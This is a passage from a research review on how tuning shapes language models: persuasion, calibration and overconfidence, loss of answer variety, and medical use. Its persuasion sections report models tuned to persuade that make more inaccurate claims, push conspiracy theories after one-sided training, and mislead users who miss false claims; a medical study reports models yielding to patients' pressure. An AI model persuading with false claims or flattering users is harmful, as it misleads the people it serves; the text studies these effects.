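This is the best evidence that ordinary post-training can change how well a model persuades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's methods, so they could not tell whether the gain came from demonstrations, preference optimisation or something else. OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025 a month later, so that update did not cause the gain.

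### Tuning a model to persuade

The same researchers also tuned models for persuasion. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 draft replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N.

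This reward model predicted changes of opinion, whereas an ordinary one predicts preferences. People may like an answer that doesn't change their opinion, so the results show what tuning for persuasion can do but provide little evidence about the effects of tuning for helpfulness.

In Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, using the persuasion reward model to select replies increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The reward model raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system from an open model.

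Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are more consistent, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

Giving models information about the person they were talking to helped surprisingly little, adding 0.43 points on average. The choice of instructions mattered more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to draw out people's views first, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

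### Why accuracy fell

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the share varied widely.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
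|---|---|---|
| SFT on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Persuasion reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use invented information, largest Llama model | −0.73 | −2.51 |

False claims do not seem to persuade people better than true ones. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, making more false claims was not associated with greater persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

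The number of checkable claims mattered a lot. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. A model that tries to make as many claims as possible probably runs out of well-supported ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

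The most persuasive combinations of model, tuning and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16%. A person talking to one of the most persuasive systems would hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

SFT is an encouraging exception, since it improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive. The persuasion reward model scored replies only on their predicted effect on opinion. A developer could subtract a penalty from that score for claims that fail a fact-check, but the researchers did not test this.

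### Why a smaller study found the opposite

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that SFT made a model more persuasive and that preference optimisation added no detectable further effect. They asked 835 Americans about ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. For each issue, participants gave their opinion before and after reading a text for at least 45 seconds. Some read neutral texts, and the rest read texts a model had written to suit their personal profile.

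The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had already altered for the experiment. They trained it on persuasive arguments with SFT, then used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. For each pair of arguments, IPO calculates the same two log ratios as DPO, but its loss is:

L = (log ratio of preferred answer − log ratio of rejected answer − 1/(2β))²

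DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1/(2β) and rises if the gap grows further.

The starting model moved opinions by 0.103 on the study's scale, rising to 0.178 after SFT and 0.185 after IPO. SFT added 0.30 standard deviations and IPO only 0.03. Neutral texts and texts by GPT-4 each moved opinions by about 0.055.

IPO may still have an effect, since a rough calculation from the group sizes shows that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.18 standard deviations to a gain of 0.24. The researchers also did not register their plan in advance. A supplementary analysis is hard to reconcile with the main one, because it puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text at all three starting attitudes examined, even though the two have almost identical averages.

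Differences in design probably explain most of the conflict with the *Science* study.

| | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A conversation, 7 turns on average | One text per issue |
| Data for SFT | About 9,000 persuasive conversations | Written arguments |
| Data on what persuades | 56,283 conversations | Pairs taken from the SFT data |
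| How they used it | To choose among 12 or more replies | To change the model's parameters |

The persuasion reward model used far more conversations than SFT did, and it chose each reply based on what the person had just written. IPO reused arguments from SFT, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

SFT also had more scope to improve the model in the smaller study, where the starting model had not yet been trained on persuasive arguments. In the *Science* study, the models could already hold a conversation and were instructed to persuade whether or not they had received the extra training. Neither study is a general test of SFT against preference optimisation, because each used one dataset and one way of training on it.

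GPT-4's poor result is more puzzling, because the figures in the *Science* study imply that a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points. Differences in issues, readers and models may explain some of the discrepancy, but the two studies are not enough to determine its cause.

### Persuasion without instructions

In the experiments on political opinions, the models were told to persuade people. An assistant normally has no such instructions, so testers also need to know how often it tries to persuade people anyway.

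In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) measured how often a tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to persuade simulated users who doubted a range of claims, using an automated evaluator to identify the attempts. They then trained the model on about 1,000 arguments about harmless subjects, leaving out any that were deliberately deceptive. After this training, the rate of persuasion attempts rose from 59% to 72% for harmless opinions and from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, but stayed at just under 80% for controversial claims.

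Before this training, the model usually described several points of view, but afterwards it more often took a side. All the training examples were one-sided, so it may simply have learned to write that way about everything. The test did not measure whether the model's attempts to persuade would have worked on real people. Even so, a company that trains a sales assistant on persuasive text should check how the assistant handles subjects unrelated to sales.

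Much less is known about the effect of ordinary tuning for helpfulness. None of these studies measures opinion change before and after standard preference optimisation of the same model. The closest comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4o, but what changed between them is unknown. A developer could test the effect directly by giving the SFT model and the final model the same instructions and randomly assigning people to one or the other. Repeating the test with a limit on reply length would be worthwhile, because a model that has only learned to write more will also make more claims.

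### Comparison with expert persuaders

Commercial models can already persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For the experiments on political opinions, the researchers told the models to rely on information but did not train them to persuade.

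| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters could be expected to do well. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

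Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance.

The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to about the same message length and speed as the debaters. Normally, the models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

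The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down models while making only about five claims per conversation, an estimate based on the reported increase after coaching. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it does not show how much each mattered.

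People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied. User ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against a model that persuades with false information.

The model's advantage extended to a small decision about real money. After a conversation, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but they had to work by text and could not paste in prepared messages. The results may not carry over to face-to-face conversations or to people who know each other.

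Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking with a person from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

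## Measuring overconfidence and loss of variety

Tuning can make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. The model then shows less doubt when it is wrong, which makes convincing errors harder to catch. Tuning can also make the model's answers to the same request more alike. These effects often occur together because both can result from moving probability onto fewer answers.

### How tuning can cause both

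Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a group, where one answer is right for 70% of them and another is right for the other 30%. A calibrated reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0, the average reward is 0.7 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.99.

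The reward was accurate here, and tuning would raise the share of correct answers from the reference model's 58% to 70%. But the tuned model gives a probability of 0.99 to an answer that is right only 70% of the time. It has also lost nearly all its variety, since two draws from it would differ less than 2% of the time, down from 42%. Concentrating probability in this way also widens the gap between a model's preferred answer and the alternatives, which helped tuned models resist mistaken claims in a request.

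The SFT loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the demonstrations. Statisticians call such a loss *proper*. If 70% of the demonstrations give the first answer, the average penalty is 0.61 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7, and 1.39 when it gives 0.99. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this property to predict which kinds of training make a model's confidence less reliable. It compared a Mistral base model with 7 billion parameters, a version trained with SFT, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO, whose loss is not proper. The DPO version's confidence was far from its accuracy, while the other two models' confidence was closer to theirs.

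Even with a proper loss, a model's confidence after SFT is only as accurate as the demonstrations, because SFT trains the model to match how often answers appear in them, whether or not those answers are true. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models learn from preference data to concentrate probability on a few responses, and that this carries over to multiple-choice questions as overconfidence. DPO had the worst results of the methods compared.

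### Calibration error

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

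If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 70 of them are right, the gap is 25 points. If the test contains no other answers, that is also the calibration error. If the model gives another 300 answers with 60% confidence and 180 are right, the gap for those answers is zero and the overall error falls to 6.25 points. The model is still just as overconfident in its 95% answers, so a tester should also look at the gap at each confidence level.

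A low calibration error does not guarantee useful confidence either. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Brier score, as defined in *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 100 answers above it is 0.27, and it would be 0.21 if the model had reported 70% confidence for each.

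### What happens to token probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. On part of MMLU, the probabilities that the GPT-4 base model gave to answers A to D closely matched how often those answers were correct. After post-training, the match was much worse. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training had changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

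Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found the same pattern in newer open models. They tested base and tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned (%) | Calibration error, base → tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 → 14.2 | 7 → 66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 29.8 | 2 → 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 39.8 | 2 → 53 |
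| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 47.8 | 4 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.1 | 6 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 32.8 | 4 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 43.1 | 6 → 45 |

Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, while calibration error rose at least fivefold. If the tuned Gemma-3-27B was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence must have been about 96%, twice its accuracy. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

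Tuning does not always damage calibration, although Hu and colleagues call the damage universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that the tuned ones had lower calibration error and a higher AUROC under all three of its methods for measuring a model's confidence. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Calibration also varies between generations of models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% at a similar probability.

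### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users normally see phrases such as "I'm certain" or "about 90% sure" rather than token probabilities. The model generates these phrases like any other text, so they may not match the probabilities behind the answer. For example, labellers' dislike of hedging could distort the wording even if the token probabilities stayed accurate. If a developer rescales the probabilities afterwards, the wording may remain just as misleading.

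Other measures of confidence fall between these two. Yeom and colleagues ask the model whether its finished answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses repeated answers to the same question and treats the share that express a given meaning as the model's confidence in that meaning. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated on this measure. Step-by-step reasoning could undo this calibration, which fits the paper's theory that calibration depends on the model having determined how likely each meaning is before it starts to write.

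Anyone who claims that a model is "well calibrated" therefore needs to say what the tester measured. For a chatbot, the most relevant test is one of the wording of its answers, because people act on that wording.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Hu and colleagues could recover much of the lost calibration without further training. They combined each parameter, or weight, of the base model with the matching one in the tuned model:

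combined weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. The main experiments used an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but plain averaging also worked.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, combining the base and tuned models with λ = 0.7 gave a calibration error of 6.5 points, compared with 32 for the tuned model alone. The combination answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, more than either the base model (31.5%) or the tuned model (29.1%). For the two largest Gemma models, the best combination scored more than 4 points higher than the tuned model on MMLU-Pro. In larger models, λ = 0.5 was a good default.

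Averaging also made the answers more varied. One combination was better than either original model at predicting how groups of people would respond. It scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

But the method undoes some of the benefits of tuning. Models closer to the base version followed instructions less reliably and produced more toxic text. The method also requires both sets of weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

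Averaging helped much less in experiments by Yeom and colleagues, who studied models trained repeatedly on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems. This training raised the calibration error of Qwen-3-4B from 9.3 to 27.3 points, and averaging reduced it only to 24.0. They also trained the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether its solutions, including the failed ones, were right. This reduced the error to 13.7 points with no loss of accuracy. The yes-or-no training made calibration worse in the smallest Llama and Qwen models, so it seems to work only in models that can already detect some of their own mistakes.

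Another option is to correct only the reported confidence, which does not restore variety. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to adjust a tuned model's, without needing the right answers. With a small Gemma model, this reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points. For a Llama model trained with SFT and DPO, the error fell from 25.2 to 5.4.

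### Two measures of variety

To measure variety, a tester collects several answers to the same request. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists. The *average pairwise distance* between the lists is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and approaches 1 if they have nothing in common.

The *Vendi score* estimates how many distinct answers the set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, divided by the number of answers. With w₁, w₂ and so on as the eigenvalues of that table, which add up to 1, the score is:

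Vendi score = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

Suppose a model writes 16 stories, eight of them copies of one story and eight copies of another that has nothing in common with it. Of the 120 pairs, 64 combine different stories, so the average distance is 64/120, or 0.53. The Vendi score is 2. If all 16 were copies of one story, the distance would be 0 and the score 1.

Counting different words or phrases can make a model's outputs look more varied when their meanings have become more alike. In one set of story requests, tuning an Olmo 3 model raised a measure of varied phrasing from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

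### The preference for familiar text

One explanation for the loss of variety is that people prefer text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They treat the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of its familiarity and write the reward as:

r(x, y) = true quality + α × ln p_ref(y | x)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution for preference optimisation gives:

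p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so tuning raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when divided by their total of 0.46. The chance that two sampled answers match rises from 46% to 65%. With a power of 5, the most familiar answer would have a probability of 0.97, even though judges thought it no better than the others.

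To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Its odds of doing so rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 for each increase of one standard deviation in the difference in log probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

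This is good evidence that judges favour familiar text, but weaker evidence that the preference causes most of the loss of variety. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The researchers also estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, their α of 0.57 is therefore equivalent to about 0.003 in the formula. With β = 0.1, that gives a power of only 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly. Typicality bias also cannot explain variety lost during SFT, which happens before any comparisons are used in training.

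### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage of tuning for three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Each model wrote 16 answers to every request in 15 sets of tasks, which included summaries, programs, fiction and contested questions. The researchers removed the reasoning before comparing the answers.

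| Line | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The figures are percentages of the base model's average pairwise distance. The average number of distinct answers, as measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 by the end of the Think and Instruct lines.

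The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT, where their demonstrations came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT for the Instruct models, which started from the Think SFT model and used answers from a wider range of sources, recovered some of that variety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing demonstrations from several different models. That seems sensible, but the two datasets also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

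DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct models, which had more variety beforehand. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, variety rose slightly. The effect of DPO therefore depends on the model it starts from, and a study of one recipe could easily attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

In the reinforcement learning stage, both lines trained on checkable rewards with no KL penalty. The Think models regained a little variety, while the Instruct models lost a little more. On school mathematics, the Instruct models lost variety equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage. The RL-Zero models kept far more variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

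Turning off the Think models' reasoning did not restore variety, because the narrowing was already in the weights. It also made their answers to hard problems less accurate.

### When SFT makes answers too alike or too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT can leave a model's answers either too alike or too varied. They divide the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split evenly between two answers, two of them agree half the time. If a model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so its ratio is 1.64. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more varied than people's.

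One study tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three models began with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth started close to 1, but a small amount of SFT on people's real answers raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. After SFT on about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, two models initially gave solutions that were too alike and two gave solutions that were too varied. SFT on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

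Training on a small sample can make a model's answers less varied than people's, or more varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but one sample trains a model to split 60/40 and another trains a model to split 40/60. The errors cancel on average, but two answers from either model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for people. A model that initially spreads its probability over many answers can instead stay too varied if it sees few examples. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the chance that two of the model's answers match differs from the chance that two people's answers match by at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points.

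A model's answers can vary as much as people's without matching them. If 80% of people support a policy and the model supports it 20% of the time, the two sets of answers are equally varied and the ratio is exactly 1. A developer should therefore also compare how often people and the model give each answer.

### Keeping variety with annotations

SFT brings a model's variety closer to that of its training data, so training on thousands of real survey answers helps but training on a narrow set of model-written answers does not. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that the variety of a model's stories followed the range of topics in its SFT data. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after tuning, the larger models' stories were usually less varied. The researchers attribute this to larger models fitting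 the narrow data more closely.

Their remedy separates the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

1. In pretraining, another model labels each passage with short tags for its topic, setting, characters and so on. The new model learns to produce the tags and then the text.
2. In SFT, each demonstrated answer has tags too, but the developers leave the tags out of the loss. The model learns how to write an answer for given tags, while its habits in choosing tags stay close to those from pretraining.
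3. In use, the model writes its own tags before answering, and the software hides them from the user.

In one example, the model chose the tag "Baghdad" and wrote a story about a character from the tags, whereas a model trained with ordinary SFT wrote about a young girl named Alice.

The researchers measured variety by the entropy of eight features of the stories, such as genre and location. Entropy is higher when a feature takes many values about equally often. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, it was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the annotations. The annotations recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary SFT. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without.

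The main drawback is that the annotations must be included from pretraining onward. Adding them only at the SFT stage left variety close to the level of ordinary SFT, so the method cannot restore variety to an existing model. The experiments also used models of at most 2.5 billion parameters and did not include preference optimisation, which could reduce variety again.

### Asking for several answers

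Users can recover some variety by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer at a time. This raised average variety scores across a range of models from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Asking for five answers without probabilities accounted for most of the increase, with scores of 18.3 for poems and 58.8 for jokes.

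*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking models for probabilities along with their answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when the prompt asked only for a list, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

Raising the temperature is less reliable. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of 14 models, links lost variety to errors in both the ranking of tokens and the shape of their probability distribution. Temperature doesn't change the ranking, so if an unsuitable word ranks above a suitable one, any increase that lets the model choose the suitable word also lets it choose the unsuitable one. Springer and colleagues found that raising the temperature of ordinary SFT models made their stories worse and, beyond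 a certain point, no longer made them more varied.

### When less variety is a gain

When a question has one right answer, a model can lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this by measuring variety again among only the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the lost variety had been among wrong programs. On IFEval, where prompts set explicit constraints, 83% of the loss remained because the tuned models satisfied those constraints in fewer different ways.

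A narrower range of correct answers may not matter to someone who needs only one, but it matters more when a developer samples many answers and keeps the most common. On school mathematics, voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was still more accurate, getting 93% right on a single attempt. Among models of similar accuracy, the more varied ones gain more from repeated attempts, which is also why base models did so well on pass@20. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate because the attempts tended to repeat the same misconception.

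Choosing between base and tuned models is harder for fiction. The base Olmo 3 model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. A tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants one bedtime story, but may not be for a novelist looking for ten ideas.

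The loss of variety is most worrying on contested questions, which may have no single right answer. On conversations from PRISM, many of them about values and controversial subjects, the variety of the Think models' answers fell by 78%. The measure does not show which views disappeared, or whether the base model had represented them fairly. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) raises the further concern that years of reading similar answers could make people think more alike.

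## Tuning and testing a model for medicine

Many of these effects appear together in medicine. Medical questions often have an agreed answer, patients and doctors judge the same reply by different standards, and a wrong answer that sounds pleasant can injure someone. Instruction tuning also had one of its clearest early successes in medicine.

### The gains from tuning

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. PaLM itself is the base model. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after supervised training on many datasets written as instructions, and Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine.

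Flan-PaLM beat PaLM at every size on three sets of medical questions when the prompt included worked examples. With better prompting, the largest version answered 67.6% of the MedQA exam questions correctly, 17 percentage points above the previous best model. Despite these exam results, clinicians found that only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers to health questions of the kind the public asks agreed with the scientific consensus.

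The researchers then used instruction prompt tuning, which puts a sequence of adjustable vectors (lists of numbers in the form the model uses for tokens) in front of the written prompt. Training uses the same loss as SFT but changes only those vectors, not the model's own parameters. Med-PaLM is therefore the same network as Flan-PaLM with a learned prompt in front of each question. Its training data consisted of just 65 questions with answers from a panel of five clinicians, who dropped any question they could not write an ideal answer to.

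A different panel of clinicians judged answers to 140 further questions without knowing where the answers came from. Five people with no medical background rated how helpful the answers were.

| Judgement | Flan-PaLM (%) | Med-PaLM (%) | Clinicians (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (lay raters) | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
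| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

The exception to the improvement was incorrect content, which rose from 16.1% to 18.7% of answers. With 140 questions and one rater for each answer, that rise could easily be chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM wrote more detailed answers, which left out less but gave it more opportunities to be wrong. Its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material about 13 times as often as the clinicians' did, a gap too large to be chance, yet the raters thought them no more likely to cause harm. The raters presumably considered most of the errors minor, though they were estimating harm from the text alone.

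### Medical knowledge without instruction tuning

A model can also have medical training and still be unable to answer in a usable form. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested Meditron-7B, a version of the Llama 2 base model that was further pretrained on medical abstracts and clinical guidelines but not instruction-tuned. The test used 200 questions from each of three medical datasets, with each question worded five ways.

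PubMedQA requires a model to answer yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, but 99.0% of Meditron's replies contained none of those words. On two multiple-choice sets, 22% to 23% of its replies did not name an option. The highest rate among the four small instruction-tuned models in the study was 10.5%.

This is good evidence that Meditron failed to follow the format, but it reveals little about how much medicine the model knows. Replies could be only 10 tokens long, so a model that began with a preamble had no room for an answer, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The tuned models also came from other model families, so they differed from Meditron in more than tuning. Base models have done well on medical calculations when the prompt included an example, which suggests that a better prompt would fix some of Meditron's failures.

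### Clinicians, patients and written criteria

A developer tuning a medical model has to decide who should judge its answers. Patients know whether they understood a reply, but they often cannot tell whether a dose is right. In the Med-PaLM study, lay raters' approval rose by about 20 points while the share of answers with incorrect content stayed roughly the same, so a reward based only on lay approval would not have reflected the remaining errors. It makes sense to have patients rate clarity and relevance, and clinicians rate accuracy and risk.

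The next decision is whether judges should give an overall preference or score each answer against written criteria. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. One answer is complete and clear but gives too high a dose. The other gives the right dose but forgets to say when to call a doctor. A clinician who clicks on the second answer leaves no record of the reason, and a reward model might learn from that click that shorter answers are better. With separate scores, the developer can combine them explicitly:

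reward = completeness + clarity − 5 × dangerous error

If the first answer scores 1 for completeness, 1 for clarity and 1 for dangerous error, its reward is −3. If the second scores 0.5, 1 and 0, its reward is 1.5. Someone still has to choose the weight of 5 on dangerous errors, and in medicine that should be clinicians.

Narrow criteria are also easier to agree on. In Peng, Wang and colleagues' *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated consultations in which a patient pressed a model for unnecessary treatment. They agreed in about 97% of cases on whether the model had given in. They agreed less on the quality of the refusals, with one physician calling 5.3% of the responses evasive and the other 10.5%.

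A panel of three AI judges agreed almost perfectly with the physicians on whether the model gave in. But the panel classed 55.8% of responses as appropriate refusals, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the physicians, and never classed a response as evasive by majority vote. AI judges can therefore count a concrete behaviour across thousands of conversations, but clinicians still need to assess how well the model handled the patient.

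A general preference dataset like HelpSteer3 cannot fill the gap, because HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip requests for medical advice. Med-PaLM was trained on clinicians' demonstrations but not on preferences, so it does not show what physicians' comparisons would add.

### Demonstrations from hospital records

Hospital records contain many ready-made demonstrations. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on 28,673 discharge summaries, each paired with the take-home instructions that hospital staff had written for the patient. One version received a 21-word instruction with each summary. The other received a 587-word instruction that described the usual structure, from the reason for admission to medication changes, follow-up appointments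 and warning signs, and asked for plain language. They tested each version with the instruction used in its training.

On 3,621 new summaries, the detailed instruction produced text much closer to what the staff had written. A score based on matching sequences of up to four words rose from 0.81% to 21.24%, and a measure of similarity in meaning rose from 78.92% to 87.05%.

These scores measure resemblance, so they are a poor guide to safety. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" would barely affect them. Some figures are also odd. A score below 1% is surprisingly low for a model that had seen so many examples of the right format, so something may have gone wrong in that training run. The detailed version also scored higher for matching word pairs (45.84%) than for matching single words (42.72%), which is almost impossible in texts of this length.

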